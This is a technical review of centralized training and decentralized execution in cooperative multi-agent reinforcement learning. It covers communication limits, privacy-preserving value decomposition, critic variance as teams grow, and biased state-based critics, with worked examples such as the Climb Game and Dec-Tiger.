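The experiment also suggests how quickly a shared network deteriorates as agents are added. Agents that asked for data at every opportunity had a tracking error of 0.6 in a group of 5, 3.7 in a group of 40, and 31.3 in a group of 50. Agents that had learned when to ask did worse in the group of 5 (1.0) and better in the group of 40 (2.0), but with 50 agents the network was overloaded and their error was still 25.0.

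Central training can resend a lost packet and wait for it, but messages that inform the next action have to arrive within the step, and each hop has to wait for the previous one. At 10 milliseconds per hop, the lowest delay in the WiFi experiment, 25 hops take a quarter of a second, or two and a half steps for a robot that acts ten times a second. If each link delivers 90 per cent of messages and nobody resends them, information has about a 7 per cent chance of getting across 25 links.

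Delay also makes learning harder. According to *CALF* (2026), earlier work showed that an agent facing a fixed delay can treat the problem as an ordinary one if it keeps track of its recent actions whose effects it has not yet observed. But the number of possible sequences of these actions grows exponentially with the delay, and no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. A warehouse robot with five actions and a delay of five steps has 3,125 sequences to consider. *CALF* reports that unhandled latency severely damages performance in practice, but that policies trained under delays become robust to them.

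A method by Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, is a recent example. Messages arrive one to five steps late, and the agents do not know how late. Each agent learns to score a teammate's messages as

$$\text{score} = \text{gain} - \lambda \cdot \text{delay cost}.$$

The gain is how much the late message improves the expected reward compared with no message. The delay cost measures how differently the agent would act if it had the up-to-date message, and λ sets the balance between the gain and the delay cost. Agents request messages only from teammates with a positive score. Senders also include a prediction of what they will observe over the next few steps, so that the message is still useful when it arrives.

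In a StarCraft scenario in which one scout and ten attackers hunt a single enemy, the method won 92 per cent of games under the mildest delays and 73 per cent under the most severe. The next-best method won 66 and 45 per cent. In a separate navigation task, agents trained only under the mildest delays earned an average reward of −1.93 under the most severe ones, almost as good as the −1.89 earned by agents trained under the most severe delays. Gao and colleagues assume, however, that every message eventually arrives and that requests take no time.

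This method depends on central training because calculating the delay cost requires the up-to-date message that the agent did not receive in time, and only a central learner has that message. Here the global information from training helps agents cope with a poor network during execution.

Other recent work reduces how often agents communicate or how much they send. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (Dolan, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) simulates satellites that act at different times and exchange data only when two of them are close together and active at the same time. Its method sent 26 per cent fewer messages than leading alternatives, with broadly similar results. With ten satellites, it used 5 per cent of possible messages, and every satellite reached its goal in 86 per cent of episodes. An older method used 8 per cent, and all its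 satellites reached their goals in every episode, with fewer collisions but longer travel times.

Duan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, limited messages to as little as 5 per cent of an observation's size. Shrinking the messages alone made teams lose more games, especially when each agent communicated with only a few others. Their method also adds random noise to each message and penalizes the sender for content that stands out from the noise, so that an agent learns to send only what improves the team's results. It matched the performance of other methods with 67 to 83 per cent fewer numbers per message.

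In the 50-robot example, a message 5 per cent the size of a 100-number observation would have 5 numbers, so one hop would send 490 numbers per step instead of 12,544. Even 25 hops would send only 12,250. But Duan and colleagues trained their agents with a central mixing network, so their results do not show that agents can learn from such short messages without one.

Fan and colleagues measured how weak links affect a team of drones after training. In one team, drones could communicate only when the signal between them was strong enough. Five drones serving ten users covered 76 per cent of them under this restriction and 78 per cent with unlimited communication. Drones that never communicated covered only 65 per cent, even though all three teams had trained with the same kind of central critic.

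Each of these studies of messages between agents used a central learner to train the team in a simulator, and the poor network was only part of the simulated task. They are good evidence that agents can learn to act with late, short or missing messages. They don't show whether a central learner could collect its data over such a network, or whether agents could train without a central learner while messages go missing. A team learning in the field would need one of these to work.

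### What the central learner sees

Sending every agent's data to one learner raises privacy concerns even when bandwidth is plentiful. In VDN, which adds up the agents' individual values, the learner pools every agent's history, actions and next observations, along with the team's reward. This hardly matters for a team of warehouse robots with one owner. But Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2023), in *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of self-driving cars, whose data can reveal where people live, worship and go at night.

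Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *MARLEM*, study another example, local markets in which homes with solar panels and batteries trade electricity. Central control would require households to hand over their consumption data. Salazar-Peña and colleagues accept that CTDE is practical but object that it still needs central coordination during training, so they built their simulator to support training without it. Training on invented households would avoid the privacy problem, though it might be less realistic.

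Gohari and colleagues found that VDN does not need to pool the data at all. Its update for agent $i$'s network, with weights $\theta_i$, is proportional to

$$\Big(r + \sum_{j} m_j\Big)\,\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial \theta_i}, \qquad m_j = \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(h'_j, a') - Q_j(h_j, a_j).$$

The first factor is the team's prediction error, which depends on the other agents only through the sum of the $m_j$, one number per agent. The second factor involves only agent $i$'s own data and network. So if the agents can calculate the sum, each can update its own network locally and get exactly the same result as the central learner. The method, PE-VDN, has three layers of protection.

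1. Each agent keeps its data and its network and calculates its own $m_j$.
2. The agents add up these numbers without revealing them, using a technique called secret sharing.
3. Each agent clips its updates and adds random noise to them, so that its later behaviour reveals little about any single piece of its training data.

Secret sharing splits each number into random pieces. Suppose agents A, B and C hold 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 101, as a clock wraps around at 12. Each agent splits its number into three pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two agents.

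| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 4 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| B splits 7 | 11 | 50 | 47 |
| C splits 2 | 90 | 8 | 5 |
| Total announced | 60 | 88 | 67 |

Each agent announces the total of the pieces it holds. These totals add up to 215, which wraps around to 13, the correct sum of 4, 7 and 2. No agent learns another's number, because any incomplete set of pieces looks random. But if A and B share their numbers, they can subtract them from 13 to get C's.

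The protection also uses bandwidth. For each past step that the team replays, every agent sends a piece to every other agent and then sends each of them a total. For 50 agents that makes 4,900 numbers, about the same as the 5,000 that direct central training sends per step. But a central learner receives each step's data once, while PE-VDN agents have to repeat the exchange every time they replay the step, because their networks have changed since. Every agent also needs to be able to reach every other agent, and the traffic grows with the square of the team size.

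Gohari and colleagues tested PE-VDN in StarCraft with three agents against three enemies. With only the first two layers, it performed about as well as ordinary VDN and better than independent learning. Adding the noise reduced the win rate to 80 per cent of VDN's. At that noise level, replacing one record in the training data can make any outcome at most about 18 times more likely, with a small allowance for exceptions. Almost all the loss therefore came from the noise, which protects the agents against someone who studies their behaviour, rather than from keeping each agent's data local.

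This result comes from one small map, and the method relies on VDN's simple sum of the agents' values. Gohari and colleagues leave QMIX, which combines those values in a more complicated way, to future work. Still, the result shows that a team can calculate a centralized update without any single computer holding everyone's data.

Dropping the central learner does not in itself protect privacy either. Gohari and colleagues considered even one number per agent too revealing to share openly, because it depends on private data. DG-MAPPO keeps data away from a central computer, but at every hop its agents send their neighbours 128 numbers calculated from their observations, and the algorithm has no step that hides them.

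### Teams whose data are already in one place

When one developer runs a team of language-model agents on its own servers, the agents' conversations are already where the learner can use them. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) calls CTDE a natural fit for such teams. During training, a central critic reads the full transcript, the records of tool use and the unfinished work. After training, each agent receives only part of the current work, a short summary from the other roles and some recent history, which keeps its input short and limits leaks between agents. The critic is the difficult part. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes a central critic as resource-intensive and unstable for small models, and instead trains all the agents on the team's shared reward. *Reinforcement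 Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) compares three ways of training a lead agent and its helpers, and describes the one with a central critic as the most expressive but also as needing the most engineering.

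## What a central critic does as the team grows

Even when one learner can freely collect the whole team's data, as in a simulator, a larger team gives its critic more inputs, more combinations of actions to evaluate, and more agents whose choices affect the same reward. Some of the difficulties come from using one critic for the whole team, but others arise whenever agents learn from a shared reward.

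### Inputs and joint actions

A critic's input grows in proportion to the number of agents. In the earlier MADDPG example, each robot contributes 52 numbers, so the critic has 520 inputs for ten robots and 2,600 for 50. The number of joint actions grows much faster. If each agent has 10 actions, a team of $n$ agents has $10^n$ joint actions, or 10 billion for a team of ten.

This exponential growth affects only algorithms that must enumerate every joint action, and MADDPG and MAPPO do not. COMA's baseline varies one agent's action at a time, so ten agents with ten actions each need only 100 evaluations per step.

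The problem returns when an algorithm needs the average value of everything the team might do next. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *DOP*, needed this average to train a critic on stored experience. On one StarCraft map with ten agents, it had 20^10 terms, or about 10 trillion. Sampling 200 joint actions worked less well as the number of agents increased. Their solution was a critic with one part per agent:

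$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i k_i(\mathbf{h})\, Q_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i) + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad k_i \geq 0.$$

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so ten agents with 20 actions each need only 200 terms. But, as with VDN, a sum cannot represent every way agents' actions interact.

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that the number of features a central critic has to represent grows linearly with the team at best, when the agents' contributions simply add up, and exponentially at worst, when every combination of actions has its own value. A decentralized critic can stay the same size however large the team is, because it receives only one agent's history and action.

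### The same gradient on average

An actor-critic algorithm adjusts agent $i$'s policy by following the gradient

$$\nabla J_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\, Q \;\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \,\big].$$

The second factor is the direction of change in the network's weights that makes action $a_i$ more likely, and $Q$ determines how far the algorithm moves in that direction. $Q$ can come from a centralized critic $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, which receives every agent's history and action, or from a decentralized critic $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$.

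Lyu and colleagues, whose co-authors include Amato, proved that the two critics give the actor the same expected gradient. The proof assumes that both have already learned the exact values for the team's current policies. In that case

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i \,\big].$$

A decentralized critic averages over what the teammates might have seen and done. A centralized critic estimates a separate value for each case, but the actor does not observe which case it is in, so its updates still average over the same cases.

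The Climb Game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, shows what this means for coordination. Two agents each choose A, B or C once and receive the same reward. The last row and column give the average reward for each choice when the other agent picks at random.

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C | Average for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Agent 2: B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
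| Agent 2: C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Average for agent 1 | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

With decentralized critics, agent 1 learns that C is worth 3.67 and A is worth −6.33, so its algorithm shifts towards C. Agent 2's does the same. A centralized critic quickly learns that (A, A) pays 11. But when agent 1 picks A, that critic returns 11, −30 or 0, each a third of the time, and the average is again −6.33. (The 2021 paper gives the value of C as 3.7 when discussing decentralized critics and 1.7 when discussing the centralized one. These are the values for agent 1 and agent 2, and neither depends on the critic.)

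In 50 runs of each method, both kinds of critic led the agents to (C, C), which pays 5. A single controller that chose both actions always found (A, A). The agents tend to stay with C because A is agent 1's best choice only when agent 2 picks A at least about 65 per cent of the time, assuming agent 2 splits its other choices evenly between B and C.

The researchers found the same pattern in a task where two agents must work together to push a heavy box to one of two destinations. The reward is 100 for the farther destination and 10 for the nearer one. Agents with either kind of critic settled for the nearer one.

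These failures come from judging each action by how well it works with the teammates' current behaviour. Independent learners do that too, so centralized critics do not cause the failures, but they do not fix them either. The theorem covers critics that receive histories. Separately, a critic that receives only the global state can bias the gradient.

### More noise in each update

Equal averages do not mean equally reliable updates. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restated the theorem without some earlier assumptions and compared the variance of the two gradients. Up to a constant factor, the difference is

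$$\mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{central}}] - \mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{decentral}}] \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\,\big\|\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big\|^2\Big] \;\geq\; 0.$$

The inner variance measures how much the team's value changes with what the teammates see and do, for a fixed history and action of agent $i$. This variance can't be negative, so the centralized critic's gradient is at least as noisy as the decentralized one's.

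An example shows how the noise grows with team size. At each step, each of $n$ agents independently chooses, with equal probability, an action that adds 1 to the team's reward or one that subtracts 1. If agent 1 picks the good action, the reward is 1 plus the sum of its teammates' contributions, which has a mean of zero and a variance of $n - 1$. The noise around agent 1's contribution of 1 therefore has a standard deviation of 3 in a team of ten and 10 in a team of 101.

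To tell its two actions apart by three standard deviations, agent 1 needs about $9(n-1)$ steps of experience, which is 81 steps in a team of ten and 891 in a team of 100. Different algorithms would use the following signals to update its actor:

| Signal, once the critics are exact | Value when agent 1 picks the good action | Noise variance, 10 agents | Noise variance, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
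| Centralized critic's value of the joint action | 1 + teammates' sum | 9 | 99 |
| The same, minus the team's average value | 1 + teammates' sum | 9 | 99 |
| The same, minus a per-agent baseline (COMA) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decentralized critic's value of agent 1's action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled reward minus expected reward (MAPPO, IPPO) | 1 + teammates' sum | 9 | 99 |

The team's average value is zero here, so subtracting it changes nothing. COMA's baseline equals the teammates' sum and removes it exactly.

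The last row matters for the argument about dropping the central learner. PPO-based algorithms weight each update by the prediction error δ, which contains the reward the team received, rather than by the critic's value for the chosen action. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained IPPO this way, using the team's reward as each agent's own. IPPO's critics receive only local observations, but its updates still carry the noise from every teammate. The variance theorem therefore gives IPPO no advantage over MAPPO.

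### Bounds on the noise, and ways to reduce it

The published bound on this effect comes from Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. For exact critics, the extra variance of the centralized gradient satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{central}}] - \mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{decentral}}] \;\leq\; (n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that any one agent's action can raise or lower the expected reward compared with that agent's average action, and $B_i$ is the largest possible size of $\nabla \log \pi_i$. This upper bound grows linearly with the number of teammates. In the example above, with one step and contributions of ±1, the extra variance equals the bound, $(n-1)B_i^2$.

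With COMA's baseline, the bound becomes $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, where $\epsilon_i$ refers to agent $i$ alone and the number of agents no longer appears. The remaining noise comes from the agent's own exploration. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is the probability-weighted average of the values, 11.7. The baseline that minimizes the variance is about 43.7, because it gives more weight to rare actions, which cause larger changes in the policy. It reduces the variance from 1,015 to 673.

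Adding this baseline to a multi-agent version of PPO made training steadier. The standard deviation of the gradient's size fell from 0.067 to 0.022 on one StarCraft map, but only from 0.337 to 0.306 on a simulated running robot with six agents. Both baselines need a critic that receives all the agents' actions, so reducing noise this way requires central training.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, doubt that such baselines are enough. They argue that COMA, QMIX and similar methods still extract each agent's signal from the shared reward, so noise from the other agents still grows with the team. This is compatible with the bound for COMA because the bound assumes an exact critic, while a real critic has to learn from the same noisy rewards.

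Their alternative uses knowledge about the task. In cloud computing, for example, a queueing model can prescribe how much work each server should have. Suppose a server should have 10 jobs and has 12. A program that sends it another job moves the system further from the target, and the algorithm can calculate this without waiting for the team's reward. The method changes MAPPO's learning signal to

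$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}_i - \alpha\,\langle x - \tilde{x},\, z_i\rangle,$$

where $\hat{A}_i$ is the usual estimate of how much better the action was than expected, $x$ is the system's condition, $\tilde{x}$ is the target, and $z_i$ is the effect of agent $i$'s action. The first term keeps its noise, so $\alpha$ has to be closer to 1 in a larger team for the total noise to stay level. In simulated cloud scheduling and power generation, the method converged within 10 episodes on average at every size up to 1,500 agents, and at scale it outperformed carefully tuned versions of both MAPPO and IPPO. It needs a good model of what the system should look like, which a team of search robots, for example, might not have.

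*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) suggests that noise in the shared reward matters more as a team of language models grows. It estimates what each agent adds to the result. The noise in one such estimate was 0.41 times that of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. Training on a less noisy signal did not help with three agents, but with nine it did better than training on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

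### When one agent's mistakes mislead the others

Teammates that perform badly also affect what an agent learns. Wang and colleagues call this centralized-decentralized mismatch. In their example, three agents each have 14 actions, and the team receives a reward of 10 for one particular combination of actions and −10 for any other.

If all three agents pick the right action 90 per cent of the time, the team succeeds in 81 per cent of the steps where agent 1 is right, for an average of 6.2. If agent 3 gets worse and picks the right action only 30 per cent of the time, that success rate drops to 27 per cent. The average drops to −4.6, because the critic returns −10 in the other 73 per cent of those steps.

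The right action is still better than the wrong ones, which always yield −10, but its margin has shrunk from 16.2 to 5.4. This weaker, noisier signal may let agents 1 and 2 drift as well, which would further weaken the signal that would have corrected agent 3. Larger teams start with smaller margins. If ten agents are each right 90 per cent of the time, the margin is 7.7.

Wang and colleagues say the loop starts when the average value of the right action becomes negative. *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a more precise condition, that the right action's average must fall below that of a worse action. The Climb Game meets this condition.

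In experiments, DOP's summed critic estimated values less accurately than the critics in COMA and MADDPG, but its gradients were much less noisy, and it performed better. On one StarCraft map, agents trained with COMA got worse after 2 million steps, while those trained with a version of DOP that differed only in its critic remained stable. In another task, five agents had to gather at a landmark and received a reward only if all arrived. Methods with an ordinary centralized critic found good solutions and then lost them.

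These experiments compare only centralized methods, so they cannot show that independent learners avoid the problem. The equal-gradient theorem suggests that independent learners have it too. The average that fell from 6.2 to −4.6 is exactly what agent 1's own critic would learn. The centralized critic adds the scatter between 10 and −10, but the fall in the average comes from agent 3.

A centralized critic can do something about the average if the algorithm uses its values differently. Chen and colleagues replace each joint value with

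$$\frac{1}{\beta}\exp\big(\alpha\,[\,Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q(s,\mathbf{a}_{\text{now}})\,]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{\text{now}}$ is the joint action that the agents currently favour, $\alpha$ controls how strongly the best outcomes stand out, and $\beta$ keeps the numbers manageable. In the Climb Game, suppose the agents favour (C, C), and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both be 1. The reward of 11 becomes about 403, the reward of 7 becomes 7.4, and −30 becomes practically zero. With a partner that picks at random, agent 1's averages are now 134.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 1.2 for C, so its algorithm shifts towards A.

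Decentralized critics cannot do this because they have already averaged the 11 together with the −30. But the method gets harder to use as the team grows. The proof that it finds the best joint action requires

$$\alpha > \frac{-\log \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}^*_{-i})}{Q(\mathbf{a}^*) - Q(\mathbf{a}^{\text{second}})},$$

where the numerator depends on how likely the teammates are to play their parts of the best joint action. If each teammate picks at random among 10 actions, this threshold grows in proportion to the number of teammates. A larger $\alpha$ also magnifies any error in the critic. The proof assumes that agents observe the full state and that the critic's values stay fixed while the policies improve.

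### A central critic may be easier to learn

The variance theorem favours decentralized critics because it assumes both kinds of critic are already exact, ignoring the work of learning the average over teammates' actions. In the example with contributions of ±1, a decentralized critic must learn that agent 1's good action is worth 1 from totals with a noise variance of $n - 1$. That takes the same 81 steps in a team of ten, or 891 in a team of 100. The critic can reuse experience, but its average becomes outdated as the teammates' policies change.

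A centralized critic also receives the teammates' actions, so the total reward contains no unexplained noise. If the critic treats that reward as a sum of individual contributions, it can work out every agent's contribution from about as many varied steps as there are agents. With a per-agent baseline, each actor would then receive a noise-free signal. If the critic doesn't assume such a sum, it might have to learn the value of every combination of actions separately, and ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations.

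Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out that learning separate policies always requires averaging over the teammates. Decentralized critics do this averaging while learning values, which makes the values less accurate. With a centralized critic, the averaging happens in the policy updates, which makes them noisier. They expect neither type to be better in every case, but because both problems may worsen with team size, they suggest starting with decentralized critics for large teams.

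### Comparisons of independent and centralized learners

A 2020 result on StarCraft cast doubt on the value of centralized critics. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on 16 maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles against the game's built-in AI, which they set to its hardest level. The table gives median win rates after 10 million training steps. The MAPPO figures come from a concurrent paper by other researchers.

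| Map | Agents against enemies | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 6 against 24 | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 against 8 | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 against 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 3m | 3 against 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 2 against 1 | 100% | 100% |

IPPO also beat QMIX on the three harder maps. Replacing IPPO's local critics with ones that received the full state made the agents do substantially worse on several hard maps. The researchers suggest that the full state may be too large or contain information irrelevant to the task.

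When the researchers removed PPO's cap on each policy change and a similar limit on changes to the critic, IPPO performed poorly on all six maps used for this test. Lowering the learning rate did not have the same effect as the cap. The IPPO agents also shared one network, so by Amato's definition they trained centrally. The result therefore supports local critics more than separate learners.

Lyu and colleagues compared simpler actor-critic methods, usually with 20 runs each, and found little difference on most tasks. Where results did differ, decentralized critics were usually more stable. In one task, two agents faced two doors, one with treasure behind it and the other with a tiger. They had to open the same door and could listen for clues first. Agents trained with a centralized critic stopped listening and opened a door they had settled on in advance. In another task, agents had to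 catch a moving target together. Enlarging the grid from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 without adding agents hurt the centralized version more, because the teammates' observations became more varied.

More recent evidence is limited and mixed. In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), MAPPO learned faster and earned higher long-term returns than independent learners in the one task tested, a board game that mixes cooperation and competition. Yang and Liu's results with much larger teams, of up to 1,500 agents, suggest that switching from MAPPO to IPPO does not solve the scaling problem. This is expected if both learn from the same noisy reward.

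### Computing time

A larger team also makes each update slower. In a single critic, a first layer of 128 units needs 66,560 weights for 10 robots and 332,800 for 50, five times as many. MADDPG has one critic per agent, so its first-layer total grows 25-fold, from about 0.67 million to 16.6 million.

*Characterizing Speed Performance of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wiggins, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports update times for several methods on ordinary processors. In ToM2C, a CTDE method in which agents infer one another's intentions and learn whom to message, an update took about eight times as long whenever the number of agents doubled. The researchers attribute this to the state, which doubles in size, and to communication between pairs of agents, which can quadruple. In NeurComm, where each agent trains on its own data and its neighbours' messages, the update time only doubled.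 If these rates held from 10 agents to 80, an update would take 512 times as long in ToM2C and eight times as long in NeurComm.

Much of that difference may come from ToM2C's learned communication. Wiggins and colleagues did not report how MADDPG, which has centralized critics but no learned messages, slows down with team size. Distributed training also has overheads. NeurComm spent 47 per cent of its update time on communication, compared with 21 per cent for MADDPG.

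Time per update is only part of what training requires. Yang and Liu point out that if the variance of the learning signal grows with the team, each update needs more experience to keep the error constant. This applies to both MAPPO and IPPO.

### Critics for neighbourhoods and crowds

A critic can cover more than one agent without covering the whole team. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses critics that, for each agent, leave out the teammates whose part of the team's value that agent cannot affect. The upper bound on the reduction in variance rises linearly with the number of agents left out. The lower bound rises with the variation in the omitted values, so the reduction is guaranteed under the paper's conditions.

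In the example with contributions of ±1, if there are 100 robots and each one's critic covers only itself and four neighbours, the noise variance falls from 99 to 4. This only works if the team's reward can be split into local parts. A robot that blocks the only charging station affects everyone, so its critic can't safely leave out any other robot's contribution.

Mean-field critics instead reduce the input by replacing individual agents with proportions. The critic in Gu and colleagues' model receives the share of agents in each place and the share of agents there taking each action. In a warehouse with 20 zones and five actions, that makes 20 + 100 = 120 numbers, whether there are 50 robots or 5,000. A critic that received every robot's observation and action separately would need 2,600 numbers for 50 robots and 260,000 for 5,000.

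Gu and colleagues' localized training combines the two ideas by using the proportions only for nearby places, so the size of the critic's input depends on the size of the neighbourhood. But mean-field methods require interchangeable agents, as Yang and Liu point out. In a warehouse with forklifts and shelf-carriers, the critic could use separate proportions for each type, but if every robot were different, it would again need one entry per robot.

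## Critics that see what the agents will not see

Shaik and colleagues object that CTDE optimizes policies with information that the agents lose at execution. The objection can apply even to a centralized critic, because the critic's estimates determine which actions training reinforces. The actor never receives the critic's inputs and so cannot learn to depend on them, but if the estimates depend on information that the agents cannot observe or infer, training can reinforce the wrong actions.

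The variance results in the last section concerned critics that receive the agents' histories. Many published critics instead receive the simulator's global state, which is shorter than a set of histories and contains no sensor errors. Lyu and colleagues showed in 2024 that this substitution can mislead the actors, because the state describes where everything is but not what the agents have observed.

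### What the state leaves out

Suppose two warehouse robots stand at a junction, and a fallen shelf blocks the left aisle. In one episode they have already looked down the aisle, and in another they have not. The robots will probably do better in the first episode, but the global state is the same in both. A critic that receives only the state has to give both situations one value. To calculate it, the critic also has to assume that the robots behave the same way in both, with action probabilities averaged over every history that leads to the state:

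$$\bar{\pi}_s(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{\mathbf{h}} \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h})\, w_s(\mathbf{h}).$$

Here $w_s(\mathbf{h})$ is the share of visits to state $s$ in which the agents had joint history $\mathbf{h}$. With discounting, later visits count for less.

This average is a particular problem when agents need to gather information. Looking down the aisle takes a step and leaves the shelf where it was. The state's value is the same before and after, so the critic's estimate reflects the step used but no benefit from looking.

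### A worked example with two doors

In Dec-Tiger, the game from the last section, two agents choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step an agent can listen or open a door, and opening a door ends the game. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. The agents cannot tell each other what they heard.

| What the agents do | Team reward |
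|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the safe door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |

(The game also has rewards for steps in which only one agent opens a door, but these do not arise below.)

Lyu and colleagues consider two agents that always listen twice and then open the door on the side where they heard the tiger less often. An agent that heard it once on each side picks a door at random. Without discounting, the true value of listening at the start can be calculated in four steps.

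1. An agent hears two correct clues with probability 0.85² = 0.7225. It hears one of each with probability 0.255 and then guesses right half the time. It therefore opens the safe door with probability 0.7225 + 0.1275 = 0.85.
2. Both agents open the safe door with probability 0.7225, both open the tiger's door with probability 0.0225, and they open different doors with probability 0.255.
3. The average reward for opening is 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 = −12.175.
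4. Listening twice costs 4, so the true value is −4 − 12.175 = −16.175.

The tiger never moves, so the state is the same at all three steps, and a state critic has no input that shows how often the agents have listened. They listen on two of every three visits to the state, so the critic's calculation gives listening a probability of 2/3 at every step:

$$Q = -2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,Q + \tfrac{1}{3}(-12.175), \qquad \text{so } Q = -18.175.$$

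A team that kept listening with probability 2/3 would listen three times on average, so the estimate includes the penalty for one extra listen.

The error can be much larger than 2. Suppose both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. The probability that it is there is 0.85⁴ / (0.85⁴ + 0.15⁴), or about 0.999. If they listen once more, both will open the right-hand door whatever they hear. Their expected return is 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 50 = 19.93, or 17.93 after the penalty of 2 for the extra listen. (The paper gives 19.93 because it leaves out this penalty.) The state critic's estimate is still −18.175.

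| When both agents listen | True value | State critic's value |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −16.175 | −18.175 |
| After each has heard the tiger once on each side | −14.175 | −18.175 |
| After both have heard it on the left twice | 17.93 | −18.175 |

This affects training through the prediction error δ, which is the reward plus the change in the critic's value. A state critic that estimates one overall value for the team's situation gives −16.175 at every step. Each listen therefore gives δ = −2 − 16.175 + 16.175 = −2, whatever the agents heard, while opening gives +4 on average. Training on these numbers discourages listening. Listening gives −2 under any policies, because the tiger stays where it is.

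A critic that receives both agents' histories can give the first listen very different values of δ. If the agents hear the tiger on the same side, the team's value rises from −16.175 to about −1.0 and δ is +13.2. If they hear it on opposite sides, the value falls to about −52.7 and δ is −38.5. The average δ is zero, which is correct for an action that these policies always take first.

Algorithms can also reduce the bias by using more of the actual rewards. Implementations of MAPPO usually add up δ over many steps, with decreasing weights, so the critic's estimates matter less. Using the full reward of each episode and only subtracting the state critic's value would remove the bias, because subtracting a number that does not depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged, but the updates would be noisier.

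### The biased gradient and its repair

A state critic can replace a history critic without bias only if, for every joint history,

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[\,Q(s, \mathbf{a})\,\big].$$

Lyu and colleagues proved that this does not hold in general. Their proof takes two histories after which every state is equally likely but the agents then behave differently. The true values differ, but the right-hand side is the same for both. In the first two rows of the table above, for example, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, but the agents will listen again in one case and open a door in the other.

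They also proved that the error can carry over into the policy gradient, so an actor that learns from a state critic may not move in the direction that improves the team's reward. The size of the error has no general limit. In the special cases without bias, the state critic's gradient is at least as noisy as a history critic's.

The repair is to give the critic both the joint history and the state. Baisero and Amato had proposed this for single agents in 2022, and Lyu and colleagues proved that it works for teams, because

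$$\mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\,\big] = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}).$$

In the last row of the table, a history-state critic would return 18 if the tiger is on the left and −52 if it is on the right. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 17.93, the true value.

Giving a critic information that the agents lack can add noise to their gradients. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a barista who has to serve coffee or tea without knowing which the customer prefers, for a reward of 1 or −1. If both preferences are equally likely, serving tea has an expected reward of 0 given what the barista knows. A critic that also receives the customer's preference values tea at 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so its signal has a variance of 1. If both critics are exact, a history-state critic's gradient is at least as noisy as a joint-history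 critic's. In practice, the critic also has to learn its values, and the state can make that easier.

### Results by task

Lyu and colleagues compared the critics on many common test tasks, mostly with 20 runs per method, and found no large differences on most of them. On the tasks where the type of critic did matter, the better type varied.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Predator and Prey | The history-state critic did clearly better than critics with only the state or only histories, especially late in training |
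| Move Box | Agents with a state critic pushed the box to the farther, better-paid destination, which agents with history critics did not |
| Recycling | No critic taught the agents to collect the large items, which need two agents at once |
| StarCraft maps, with COMA | The state critic did best on most maps |

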